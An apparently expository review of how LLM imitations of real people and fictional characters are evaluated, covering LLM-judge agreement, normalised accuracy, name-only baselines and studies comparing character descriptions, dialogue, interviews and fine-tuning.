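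Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, instead tested whether models prefer the same replies as people do. Three annotators read pairs of replies to the same conversation, and the researchers kept a pair only if one reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 69.1% of the pairs, GPT-5 on 67.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 65.2%, where chance would give 50%. On staying in character, all three models scored between 65% and 67%. These models are now at least a year old, but GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o, so a stronger general model isn't necessarily a better judge. A small model that the researchers trained on human rankings reached 88.3%, though those rankings followed much the same criteria as the test. Its weakest category was staying in character, at 80.3%.

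Other studies found closer agreement. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), the judge and the majority of three annotators agreed on 90% to 100% of comparisons between characters, depending on the quality they were rating. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, whose scores correlated with each other at 0.88.

Much of this variation probably comes from how much the replies differ. *EvolvingWorld* compared models of very different strength, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit et al., 2026) measured the effect directly by showing annotators 300 pairs of imitated interview answers and asking which answer was closer to what the person had really said.

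| Difference between the judge's two scores (five-point scale) | How often people agreed with the judge |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45.6% |
| 2 points | 74.5% |
| 3 points | 93.6% |
| 4 points | 100% |

An LLM judge can tell a good imitation from a bad one, but when it scores two replies only one point apart, its ranking of them is about as accurate as chance. Averaging over thousands of replies cancels random errors but not a consistent bias, such as the preference for its own writing that CoSER suggests GPT-4o may have.

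Different judges can also reach different, even opposite, results from the same answers. When GPT-4.1 imitated public figures given only their names, GPT-4o scored its answers 3.27 out of 5 for similarity to the real ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 2.60 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 2.21. On personality, adding 1,000 of the person's earlier interview answers to the prompt raised the score from 71.0% to 75.6% according to GPT-4o, but lowered it from 79.4% to 69.8% according to Gemini.

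The choice of agreement measure also matters. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports 88% agreement within one point for personality ratings, but only 62% exact agreement. On a five-point scale, a judge that always answered 3 would be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning agreement at chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. For replies to instructions written for a particular role, kappa was only 0.44, although exact agreement was 72%. The only human annotator in this comparison was one of the study's authors. In one part of the validation for *ArcANE* (2026), annotators saw the judge's verdict before they adjusted its scores, which probably drew their scores towards it, though the study also included a blind check.

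People also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match their opinions. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026), five annotators familiar with role-playing dialogue rated 450 lines rewritten in a character's voice. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to kappa but allows for several raters, was 0.61 on whether the lines preserved the meaning, 0.56 on whether they sounded natural and 0.55 on overall usability.

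### Can people pick out the real person?

In the most direct test, people try to tell the real person from the imitation. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, points out that such tests can measure whether a system seems human or whether it seems to be one particular human. Someone who has never met the target can judge only the first, so Brunet treats a stranger, a colleague and a spouse as different measuring instruments. He conjectures that good style and a plausible character are enough to fool strangers in a short test, while people close to the target will also notice missing memories and, over a long period, a failure to change as the target would.

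He also defines a score. If a judge picks correctly in a share *a* of the trials, the judge's advantage is

advantage = |2*a* − 1|

and the imitation's indiscernibility is 1 minus this advantage. A judge who is right half the time has no advantage, and one who is right 90% of the time has an advantage of 0.8. The absolute value matters because a judge who is usually wrong has also detected a difference. GPT-4o's 33% on podcast transcripts gives an advantage of 0.34, even though it drew the wrong conclusion.

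The score needs many trials. In the Wellyanto study, players were right in 17 of 30 rounds, an advantage of 0.13. Pure guessing over 30 rounds would give an average advantage of about 0.14, because the score counts any departure from half right, in either direction, as skill.

### Normalised accuracy

People don't always give the same answer twice, so a model shouldn't have to match every answer to get full marks. Researchers therefore often divide the model's accuracy by the person's consistency. If a model matches 66 of a person's 100 survey answers, and the person repeats 80 of those 100 answers two weeks later, the normalised accuracy is 66/80 = 0.825.

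*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used this method with 1,052 Americans who twice answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes. On average, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers. As a baseline, the researchers guessed the sample's most common answer to each question for every participant. These guesses were right 59.3% of the time, which, divided by 79.5%, gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.75.

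A score of 0.825 is therefore less impressive than it looks. If giving the most common answers, ignoring the person, would match 59 of their 100 answers, the model has covered (66 − 59) / (80 − 59), or one third, of the distance from that baseline to the person's own consistency of 80. Papers should always report the score for the most common answers beside a normalised score.

A person's consistency isn't a true upper limit on a model's accuracy either. Suppose Joan has an 80% chance of saying yes each time she is asked a certain question. Two of her answers would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always said yes would match her 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18. The method of averaging can also change the result. For one set of simulations, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 with participants' personality scores, compared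 with 0.95 for the participants' own retest. Dividing these gives 0.91, but the normalised score in their table is 1.00, probably because they divide for each person before averaging, so a few people with inconsistent answers can raise the average.

### High accuracy without telling people apart

Suppose five people answer a question on a five-point scale. Model A gives the same answer for all five, and model B's answer is always one point too low.

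| | Real answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Person 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Person 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Person 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Mean error** | | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| **Accuracy (1 − error/4)** | | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| **Correlation** | | undefined | 1.00 |

The largest possible error is 4 points, so model A's mean error of 0.4 gives an accuracy of 0.90. But model A's answers don't show who differs from whom. Model B has lower accuracy and never gives an exactly correct answer, but it ranks all five people correctly.

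Correlation measures this ability. It is the covariance of the real and simulated answers divided by the product of their standard deviations, which measure how spread out the answers are. Model A's answers are all the same, so the calculation would divide by zero and the correlation is undefined.

Correlation can also be misleading if researchers calculate it across one person's answers rather than across people. Park and colleagues calculated it this way for personality. Simulations that used only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73 on the Big Five, yet their mean error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same error as giving every participant the sample's average. Most people probably share a broad pattern, such as rating themselves more agreeable than neurotic, so a typical profile will correlate with almost anyone's.

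*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* calls this failure to distinguish people insufficient individuation and lists it among five distortions in digital twins. Park and colleagues tested for it by creating a generic simulation with no information about the person. Among 200 participants, the demographic simulations agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person they represented 61% of the time. They also varied less than people did, with a standard deviation 0.70 times the participants'.

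### What the model already knew

Researchers need a name-only baseline, in which the model answers as the target given only the target's name, to separate the effect of the supplied data from the model's prior knowledge of a famous target.

Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to speak as a particular public figure and tested it on multiple-choice questions drawn from that person's interviews. Given only the person's name, it answered 85.9% correctly. Adding a Wikipedia profile raised this to 86.0%, and the best method, which put 1,000 earlier interview answers in the prompt, reached 89.3%. The interviews added only 3.4 points over the name-only baseline, so reporting 89.3% alone would overstate their contribution.

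Prior knowledge may not account for the whole 85.9%, because some wrong options might be implausible for anyone, and the model could rule them out without knowing whose answer it was. Another baseline, with neither the name nor the data, would show how many questions the model can answer this way.

Even when the model has no prior knowledge of the target, a profile may get credit for behavior the model would have shown without it. Zhang and colleagues measured this in *ANIMASK* at 3,846 points where a character had to make a choice. They labelled each action on a five-step scale from giving way to crossing a line by force or deception. A judge read the character's profile and the situation, with the action hidden, and decided which steps would fit the character. They then replayed each moment without the profile, keeping only the character's name, location and factual memories.

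Adherence is the share of choices that fit the profile. Efficacy is the share that fit the profile and also differ from what the model chose without it. If Joan's profile calls for a refusal and the model refuses Kieran with or without the profile, the choice counts towards adherence but not efficacy. The model's default already fitted the profile in three choices out of four, and adding the profile improved the outcome in fewer than one in five. Because the scale has only five steps, efficacy misses changes in how a character refuses, which might matter a great deal for Joan.

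### Judges who don't know the target

Chen and colleagues warn that an LLM judge may know too little about an unfamiliar character to assess the character's knowledge and thoughts. Researchers usually give the judge a profile to address this. Suppose a judge has Joan's five-line profile and has to choose between two replies to Kieran's request for more time, one from Joan and one from her colleague Martin, who held him to Friday at four. Both replies fit the profile, and the judge might even prefer Martin's, since Joan's seems to grant the extension.

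When a judge scores replies against a profile that the model was also given, the score mainly measures whether the model followed the description. The test omits any fact or habit missing from the profile, so this method favours description data over dialogue data. Comparing replies with a reference reply that the model has never seen avoids the problem. Li and colleagues could do this because they studied public figures, who leave a long record of interviews.

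The alternative is to ask people who know the target. Chen and colleagues note that it is hard to recruit annotators who know even published characters well enough to judge an imitation. For Joan, the only candidates are her son, friends, colleagues and pupils, and Kieran has never heard her talk to Callum.

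## Which kind of data makes fictional characters more faithful?

Fictional characters are the easiest targets to test, because the book or script records what they said and did. The ideal experiment would compare a model given a description of a character with the same model given an equal length of the character's dialogue. Most researchers have instead added one kind of data to the other, so the prompt with both kinds is also longer. Their results still suggest that the best kind of data depends on which aspect of the character the model is meant to imitate. Sample dialogue seems to help most with a character's manner. A description helps most with decisions that come from the character's personality, while passages from the story help more with some decisions that come from events.

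### Sample dialogue on top of a description

*RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) took 100 characters from scripts, 95 of them English and 5 Chinese, and used GPT-4 to write a short description and a list of catchphrases for each. It then tried three prompts. The first had instructions but no sample dialogue, the second added sample exchanges from the script as ordinary text, and the third presented such exchanges as earlier turns of the character's chat with the user.

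GPT-4 ranked the replies to questions about the Chinese fictional characters. The prompt without sample exchanges came first 9.3% of the time, the one with exchanges as text 29.8%, and the one with exchanges as chat turns 63.3%. The prompts differed in length because only two contained exchanges, but layout probably explains most of the gap between those two.

The retrieved exchanges did not improve the models' knowledge of the character. On questions about the character's own life, GPT-4's word overlap with the reference answers barely changed, from 23.4 without the exchanges to 23.6 with them. The overlap fell from 38.1 to 36.7 and from 34.1 to 25.3 for two small models that the researchers had fine-tuned. The researchers suspect that the search returned too many irrelevant lines, which distract small models more than large ones.

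### Training on generated answers

RoleLLM also tested fine-tuning, with three scores based on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. The style score compares a reply with one that GPT-4 wrote in the character's voice. For example, when the request is to count the items in a list of three fruits, the reference reply for Hannibal Lecter gives the right number and compliments the selection. The accuracy score compares the reply with an ordinary correct answer, and the knowledge score uses questions about the character's life. The table shows scores for the English characters.

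| Model | Style | Accuracy | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, no further training | 12.9 | 12.3 | 25.5 |
| Trained on raw scripts | 8.3 | 5.1 | 10.8 |
| Trained on general instructions (Alpaca) | 24.2 | 35.3 | 27.0 |
| Trained on generated role-play (RoleLLaMA) | 32.9 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4 with description and sample dialogue | 57.6 | 53.2 | 32.3 |

Accuracy came mostly from general instruction training, since Alpaca nearly matched RoleLLaMA without any role-play data. Style improved with the in-character answers that GPT-4 had written, and the improvement carried over to ten characters outside the training data, where RoleLLaMA scored 41.3 and plain LLaMA 13.2. Knowledge depended on a separate set of questions and answers that GPT-3.5 had written from the characters' descriptions and scripts. Without that set, the knowledge score fell from 38.1 to 21.4. The gain in knowledge did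 not carry over to the ten new characters, where RoleLLaMA scored 25.7 and plain LLaMA 25.5.

Training on raw scripts made the model worse at everything, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that scripts need cleaning. The test may also be unfair to scripts. GPT models wrote the reference answers for style and knowledge, so a model that learned to talk like a screenwriter's character would share fewer words with those answers. The scripts were also multi-turn conversations, while the test used single questions. The CoSER researchers restored the scene around each line of dialogue from novels, and training on that data did raise their models' scores. RoleLLM didn't train its versions on equal amounts of text, so the table can't separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of its quantity.

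### Decisions at a turning point

In the INCHARACTER experiment by Wang and colleagues, adding remembered scenes to descriptions barely changed GPT-3.5's scores on the Big Five. In *Character is Destiny*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) nevertheless cite that study when they warn that using only one kind of data may lose information. Their own test, LifeChoice, supports that warning much better.

LifeChoice has 1,462 decisions by characters in 388 novels. In one of them, Jean Valjean is a respected mayor living under a false identity, and a court is about to convict an innocent man in his place. The model must choose whether he keeps silent, urges the man to escape, looks for a legal loophole or gives himself up. GPT-4 wrote the questions from SuperSummary's study guides, with wrong options that would be plausible for an arbitrary person, and ten students removed poor questions. The researchers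 avoided very popular books and replaced names with placeholders, to limit how much models could rely on prior knowledge.

The model couldn't read the whole novel up to the decision, so it received one of several shorter versions. These are GPT-4's results. Guessing would give 25%.

| What GPT-4 read | Correct |
|---|---|
| Passages retrieved from the novel | 35.7% |
| Description that GPT-3.5 wrote from the novel | 47.0% |
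| Description by literary experts | 55.2% |
| Expert description and retrieved passages | 62.9% |
| The same, with the description guiding retrieval | 68.0% |

The three kinds of description had the same limit of 5,000 tokens, so the comparison between the experts and GPT-3.5 is roughly fair. The comparison between description and passages is not, and neither is the gain from combining them, because the combined prompt contains more text. The passages also include narration, so they are only partly dialogue data. The experts had read the whole book, so their analysis may still hint at the ending even though GPT-4 cut their text at the point of decision.

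The advantage of description depended on why the character acted. For decisions that GPT-4 classed as driven by personality, a description alone gave 62.1% and passages alone gave 35.9%. For decisions driven by intrigue and betrayal, passages did better, by 53.9% to 48.8%. A description covers a character's personality, but it may leave out the conversation in which they learned that a friend had betrayed them.

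In the best method in the table, the model first finds the parts of the description that bear on the decision, then searches the novel for passages that match them. A search of Joan Pettifer's messages for "colleague faked a safety check" might find nothing. But her profile describes her as strict about laboratory safety, and a search for that could find the day she closed a classroom over a gas tap. This avoids some of the difficulty that retrieval has with matching situations.

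Three students also answered questions on six novels they had never heard of. They got 92.0% right after reading the full text and 66.8% after reading the same combined description and passages as GPT-4, which scored 63.1%. Most of the students' loss came from what the shortened version left out. The comparison covered at most 30 characters, so the small gap between students and GPT-4 means little. In the CoSER study, plain Llama 3.1 70B did far better on LifeChoice than GPT-4 did here. A better model alone can't explain so large a difference, so that version of the test probably supplied different context.

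### Predicting one action after another

BehaviorChain tests whether a model can predict a person's smaller choices, each of which affects the next. Li and colleagues extracted 10 to 20 successive actions for each of 1,001 people from novels and biographies. Given the person's profile, a summary of their history and their actions so far, the model picks the next action from four options. GPT-4o was right 51.5% of the time for fictional characters and Llama 3.1 70B 53.1%. Both did better on the people in biographies, at 60.2% and 61.7%.

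Li and colleagues did not compare description with dialogue, but they tested how much history a model needs. Accuracy fell steadily as they deleted the most recent chapter summaries, while deleting the earliest ones made little difference. Seeing more of the character's actions helped only briefly. Accuracy rose from 40.2% on the first five actions to 44.0% on the next five, but was 40.5% on the last five, though later actions may also be harder to predict. When the model had to rely on its own earlier choices instead of the real ones, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 42.0%. When an imitation runs by itself, nobody corrects its record, so a mistake about the character becomes part of the evidence for its next decision.

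*ACTOR* turned such sequences into training data. It used language models to extract speech and other actions from 143 literary works, then arranged them in the order in which events happened, which can differ from the order in which the book tells them. Each action comes with the thought before it and the reaction after it. A model also invented alternative actions that would fit the scene but not the character, and training used 270,856 pairs of an original action and an invented one.

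Let D be the log of how many times more likely the trained model makes an action than the original model did. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(β(D_real − D_invented)) − α · (average log-probability of the real action's tokens)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α and β are constants. The first term rewards the model for favouring the real action over the invented one. The model could do that just by making the invented action less likely, so the second term also rewards it for making the real action more likely.

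The researchers tested the models on 17,560 choices between four actions, with names and titles removed. They also used a new judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, for the CoSER conversation test, so those scores aren't comparable with the original ones. Three of the models started from Llama 3.1 8B, so we can directly compare training on conversations with training on actions.

| Training added to Llama 3.1 8B | Next action correct | Conversation: average | Conversation: character fidelity |
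|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 7.4 | 16.4 |
| Novels' conversations (CoSER-8B) | 57.4% | 19.8 | 30.8 |
| Actions in story order (ACTOR) | 78.0% | 17.3 | 21.1 |

Each kind of training helped most on the test that resembled it. Training on conversations improved conversation but made the model worse at choosing actions. Training on actions improved both, but left the model less faithful in conversation than training on conversations did. Every model had the same context in the action test, so prompt length cannot explain the difference there. The training sets also differed in size and method, and both contain speech, so the table does not isolate the effect of dialogue versus action.

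Part of the gain on the action test may also come from the test's format. In one printed example, the correct answer is that a man "behaves agreeably" when he meets a baronet's daughter. The invented alternatives have him treat her with open disdain, defer slavishly to her father or press her hand "with ardent presumption". A reader could choose correctly just by picking the moderate option, and a model trained on hundreds of thousands of similar pairs could learn to do the same. The improvement did carry over to conversation, where the model has no options to choose from, but character fidelity did not always improve. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average score rose from 24.7 to 28.4 while character fidelity fell from 43.0 to 38.5.

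Removing names doesn't remove prior knowledge either. In one example, a cold man who once hated Christmas has a change of heart and raises his clerk's salary. He is recognisably Scrooge from *A Christmas Carol*. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B had him punish the clerk for being late, while the trained version chose the raise. The profile described his change of heart, so the untrained model had the facts it needed but gave too much weight to his old reputation.

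The researchers also removed parts of the context one at a time. Leaving out either the profile (typically 120 words) or the character's most recent actions lowered the accuracy of all three ACTOR models. Leaving out important decisions from earlier in the story changed accuracy by no more than half a point for the two Qwen models and slightly raised it for the Llama model. The profile may already have covered those decisions. BehaviorChain likewise found that early history mattered little.

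### When the dialogue belongs to a type

Dialogue can also come from people who resemble the target. Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B on about 582,000 texts. Most were forum posts by people who had stated their Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 four-letter personality labels. About an eighth were everyday dialogues that a program had labelled. The models then played two people of assigned types in three scenes, such as neighbours arguing over a face mask, and three LLM judges guessed the types.

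The untuned models did better on nearly every measure. Judges correctly identified untuned Ministral's characters as introverts or extroverts 59.6% of the time, but the rates for its two tuned versions were 46.2% and 44.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. For thinking versus feeling, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 73.8% and 72.9%. Krabbe and Shi advise caution because the judges often disagreed, especially on sensing versus intuition, where agreement was close to chance. Text length can't explain the difference between tuned and untuned models, because both received the same prompts.

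The posts probably taught the models how people write on forums. One generated speaker signs off with "Love you lots!" after harsh criticism. The earlier experiment by Ran and colleagues also used personality data and did improve role-play, but its training answers came from models playing particular characters. A label shared by thousands of strangers does little to help a model connect a way of talking with one person. Krabbe and Shi's result is evidence against training on a personality type, but it provides little evidence about training on one character's own lines.

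### Characters the model doesn't already know

Most characters in RoleLLM and CoSER are famous. Uehara and Inaba (2025) built *A Persona Dialogue Dataset of Lesser-Known Characters* to reduce the effect of models' prior knowledge. It contains 5,137 dialogues by 608 characters from 96 novels on a Japanese site for amateur novelists, and 61 of the novels have no Wikipedia article. Crowd workers extracted the dialogue and every sentence that described a character, and GPT-4 rewrote those descriptions in the first person and in the character's voice.

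The models had to write the character's next line. Every prompt contained the conversation so far and up to five sample dialogues, and half the prompts also included a description of the character. The experiment therefore measures only what a description adds to dialogue. Prompts with a description could also be longer, because it could add 3,500 characters of text to a maximum of 3,000 for the samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the replies from 1 to 5. These are the results for a Japanese version of Llama 3.1 8B on fictional characters outside its training data.

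| Fine-tuned on the dataset? | Prompt | Fits the description | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Sample dialogue | 3.32 | 3.03 |
| No | Sample dialogue and description | 4.12 | 3.79 |
| Yes | Sample dialogue | 4.35 | 4.21 |
| Yes | Sample dialogue and description | 4.44 | 4.25 |

The description greatly helped the untuned model, even though it already had examples of the character talking. Some of the gain in style probably comes from GPT-4's rewriting, which put the character's voice into the description. After fine-tuning on other characters' dialogue, the model gained less than 0.1 from the description. When people judged which of the tuned model's replies better reflected the description, they preferred the reply generated with it in 37 cases and the one generated without it in 34, with 29 ties. Uehara and Inaba conclude that models need fine-tuning before they can use a description consistently.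 Their word-overlap scores fit that conclusion, but the description raised the judge's scores most before fine-tuning.

Training on a character's own dialogue had mixed effects. With the description in the prompt, fine-tuning raised Llama's style score by 0.87 for characters in the training data and by 0.46 for new ones. Qwen3-8B's score rose by 0.45 and 0.51, so it gained no more on characters it had trained on. Much of the improvement is therefore general skill at role-play, as with OSPD. The dataset has only about eight dialogues per character, which gives a model little chance to learn one person's voice. The novels are free to read online, and the Llama version had extra training on Japanese web text, so that text may have included some of these characters.

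## For public figures, do interviews beat a biography?

Public figures usually have both a Wikipedia biography and years of recorded interviews. Because they keep giving interviews, researchers can hold back a person's latest answers and test the imitation against them. Li and colleagues did this in InterviewSim, which compares description and dialogue data for the same real people.

### The interviews and the test

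The corpus covers 1,000 people from film, music, sport, business, science and other fields. GPT-4.1 screened the transcripts, and annotators then checked about 32,000 records and kept 73.5% of them, leaving 23,536 interviews that total 11,464 hours. GPT-4.1 split the interviews into 671,424 question-answer pairs. It also removed hesitations and repaired broken sentences, so the text lost some of each person's manner of speech.

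The oldest 80% of each person's interviews were available for the imitation, and the test questions came from the newest 20%. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, imitated 100 people who each had more than 1,000 earlier answers. Li and colleagues scored its answers to 30,355 questions in four ways.

For content similarity, an LLM judge compares the reply with the real answer on a scale of 1 to 5 and ignores differences in wording. For factual consistency, the judge compares the reply with a list of facts drawn from the test interviews and labels it as supported, neutral or contradictory:

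contradiction ratio = contradictory replies / all replies

A vague reply counts as neutral, so a model can lower its ratio by committing itself to less.

For personality, the judge reads all the replies and rates each Big Five trait as low (1), neutral (2) or high (3). It rates the person's real answers in the same way, and the two profiles give the score:

alignment = 1 − (sum of the five differences) / 10

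If a singer's real answers rate high on openness and extraversion, and the imitation rates neutral on both but matches on the other three traits, the alignment is 1 − 2/10 = 80%. Each one-step difference on a trait lowers alignment by 10 percentage points, so an imitation that rates neutral on every trait always scores at least 50%.

The last measure, a multiple-choice test of things the person said, needs no judge. The wrong options include the opposite of the right answer and a near miss. A stricter version of the score deducts a full point for choosing the opposite and half a point for any other mistake.

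Annotators also reviewed the judge's labels on 300 replies. They found it right about whether there was a contradiction 88.3% of the time, though they saw its label and explanation first, which may have swayed them. Of 300 sampled facts, 10 contradicted the interviews they came from, and a researcher agreed with the marked answer on 294 of 300 multiple-choice questions. Nobody checked the personality ratings by hand, but the judge rated older and newer interviews with the same people, and the two profiles matched by 89.4% on average, so an imitation can't be expected to score much higher than that.

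### What the interviews added

Each cell with three numbers gives the scores from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in that order. Lower is better for contradictions.

| In the prompt | Tokens (approx.) | Content (1–5) | Contradictions (%) | Personality (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 50 | 3.27 / 2.21 / 2.60 | 7.1 / 19.9 / 16.3 | 71.0 / 71.8 / 79.4 | 85.9 |
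| Short Wikipedia profile | 200–500 | 3.31 / 2.17 / 2.62 | 6.3 / 20.1 / 16.2 | 68.0 / 74.0 / 79.6 | 86.0 |
| Long Wikipedia text | 2,500 | 3.39 / 2.19 / 2.67 | 5.7 / 18.6 / 16.6 | 70.0 / 72.6 / 80.2 | 85.9 |
| 100 answers in date order | 10,000 | 3.24 / 2.50 / 2.80 | 6.1 / 16.2 / 13.8 | 74.8 / 72.8 / 82.4 | 87.3 |
| 500 answers in date order | 45,000 | 3.31 / 2.58 / 2.82 | 5.7 / 12.7 / 10.8 | 75.6 / 68.0 / 70.8 | 88.5 |
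| 1,000 answers in date order | 90,000 | 3.34 / 2.62 / 2.86 | 5.7 / 12.4 / 10.4 | 75.6 / 70.2 / 69.8 | 89.3 |
| 100 retrieved answers | 10,000 | 3.52 / 2.61 / 2.94 | 6.3 / 14.9 / 12.6 | 78.4 / 75.6 / 84.0 | 87.7 |
| 50 retrieved and 50 recent | 10,000 | 3.54 / 2.58 / 2.97 | 5.8 / 14.3 / 12.5 | 77.4 / 74.2 / 84.0 | 87.5 |

Wikipedia articles helped little beyond the name alone, presumably because GPT-4.1 already knew their contents. Replies scored 0.21 to 0.44 points higher on content with retrieved interview answers than with the short profile, under all three judges. The interview answers also cut contradictions by about 5 points with Claude as judge and 4 with Gemini, but there was no change with GPT-4o, which labelled about a third as many replies contradictory as Claude did.

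The interviews' 3.4-point gain in recall grew steadily with the number of answers. The high score with only a name may be partly due to how the questions are written. On a three-option version of the test covering all 1,000 people, the name-only model was right 88.2% of the time when the correct option was the longest and 80.2% when it wasn't.

The judges began to disagree about personality when the prompts got longer. Going from 100 answers to 500, both in date order, lowered the alignment score by 4.8 points with Claude as judge and by 11.6 with Gemini, but hardly changed it with GPT-4o. With 1,000 answers, Claude and Gemini both scored the imitation below the version given only a name. One possible cause is the length of the replies. The judge's instructions treat brief answers as a sign of introversion and unnecessary sentences as a sign of extraversion, so a longer prompt could have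 changed the personality score by changing how much GPT-4.1 wrote.

Other results depend on which people are in the sample. For the 100 people, the method that used 100 answers in date order got the lowest content score in the table from GPT-4o. When Li and colleagues repeated three of the methods on all 1,000 people, that method scored highest, at 3.43, against 3.27 each for the name and the Wikipedia profile. The interviews and the Wikipedia profile had the same contradiction rate, 8.5%.

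### Kind of data or amount of data?

The long Wikipedia text was meant to control for length, but it is still much shorter than the 100 question-answer pairs. The pairs average 99 words each, for a total of nearly 10,000 words, while the Wikipedia text is capped at 10,000 characters, or roughly 1,600 words. The cap cut off 97 of the 100 articles. Wikipedia biographies tend to begin with a summary and the person's early life, so many of the shortened texts probably end before the recent years that the test interviews discuss.

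In another experiment in the same study, Li and colleagues varied the number of interview answers in the prompt and also tried choosing them at random. These scores match GPT-4o's in the main table, so they allow a fairer comparison with the long Wikipedia text.

| In the prompt | Words (approx.) | Content | Contradictions | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Wikipedia text | 1,600 | 3.39 | 5.7% | 70.0% |
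| 10 retrieved answers | 1,000 | 3.46 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| 100 random answers | 9,900 | 3.38 | 6.9% | 76.0% |
| 100 retrieved answers | 9,900 | 3.52 | 6.3% | 78.4% |

Ten well-chosen answers scored higher than a longer biography on content and personality, so length alone doesn't explain the interviews' advantage on these measures. A hundred random answers were no better than the biography on content, which suggests that the content gain comes from choosing the right answers. Any interview answers seem to help with personality. The biography had the fewest contradictions, but GPT-4o is the judge with the smallest differences on that measure, and the gaps are about a point or less. Nobody searched the biography for passages relevant to each question, which might have raised its scores too.

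The test also favours interviews, because the task is to predict what the person will say in another interview, and famous people are often asked the same things. For the quarter of test questions most similar to earlier ones, retrieval raised the content score over the name-only version by 0.45 to 0.67 points, depending on the judge. For the least similar quarter, the gain was 0.14 to 0.24. Repetition therefore explains much of the advantage, but not all. Memorisation by GPT-4.1 is a less likely explanation, since the gain also appeared on questions from interviews held after its training data ended in June 2024.

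Every method did worst on plain facts such as origins, education and habits, contradicting the record in roughly 16% to 23% of replies. One person said they consumed about 800 milligrams of a substance a day, but the imitation's answer was 100 to 250. The rate was below 3.5% for questions about motives and values. Beliefs are easier to guess from a public image, and replies about them are harder to prove wrong.

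### Training on the interviews

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, using LoRA. One version had a separate LoRA add-on for each of the 100 people, trained on about 1,375 of that person's answers. Another had a single add-on shared by all 1,000 people.

| Qwen3-8B | Content | Contradictions | Personality | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 2.67 | 14.7% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
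| 100 answers in the prompt | 2.73 | 13.8% | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained on one person | 2.44 | 16.6% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Trained on all 1,000 people | 2.33 | 18.2% | 61.4% | 76.3% |

Compared with putting interview answers in the prompt, training on one person raised the personality score by 3 points, but it also raised contradictions from 13.8% to 16.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches a model how someone communicates but not what they know. However, multiple-choice recall rose by 3.6 points, which doesn't fit that account. The trained model may have learned facts well enough to recognise them among the options but not to use them reliably in a free answer. The personality gain is also less than a third of a step on one trait, and the score measures broad traits rather than style. The experiment doesn't include a trained model with interview answers in its prompt, which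 would be the natural way to get both benefits.

The single add-on for everyone did worst on three of the four measures. Its personality score of 61.4% suggests that it blended the people together.

### Imitating authors

Fine-tuning did much better in a study of literary style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) chose 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, and asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate these authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which contained an outline of the passage, a description of the author's style and 20 excerpts from the author's work. The prompt therefore combined description with the author's own words, though in prose rather than dialogue.

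The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Each training example paired a summary of a passage with the passage itself. Readers saw the author's original next to two imitations, one by a human and one by the AI, and chose the imitation closer in style without knowing who had written each.

| Readers | Chose the prompted AI | Chose the fine-tuned AI |
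|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | about 29% | 74% |
| 516 college-educated general readers | about 51% | 80% |

The published results are odds ratios, and the figures for the prompted AI are converted from them. The published ratio of 8.16 for trained writers corresponds to the 74% in the table, not to an eightfold preference for the fine-tuned AI.

The AI was compared with skilled writers imitating the authors, not with the authors themselves, so the result shows only that the fine-tuned model was better at pastiche than a skilled writer. The two columns also differ in more than method, since three models imitated 50 authors in one and GPT-4o alone imitated 30 in the other. Still, the fine-tuned model did better on style for 29 of the 30 authors. Imitations were no better for authors with more published text.

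This doesn't conflict with the Qwen result. The outline specified what had to happen in the passage, so the model only had to imitate the author's style and needed no facts about the author's life. Fine-tuning also removed much of what makes AI prose detectable. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

The readers judged by different criteria. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons judges gave in an experiment of the same design. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. In the 2025 study, general readers barely agreed about which prompted passage was closer in style (kappa 0.10), while trained writers agreed far more (0.58).

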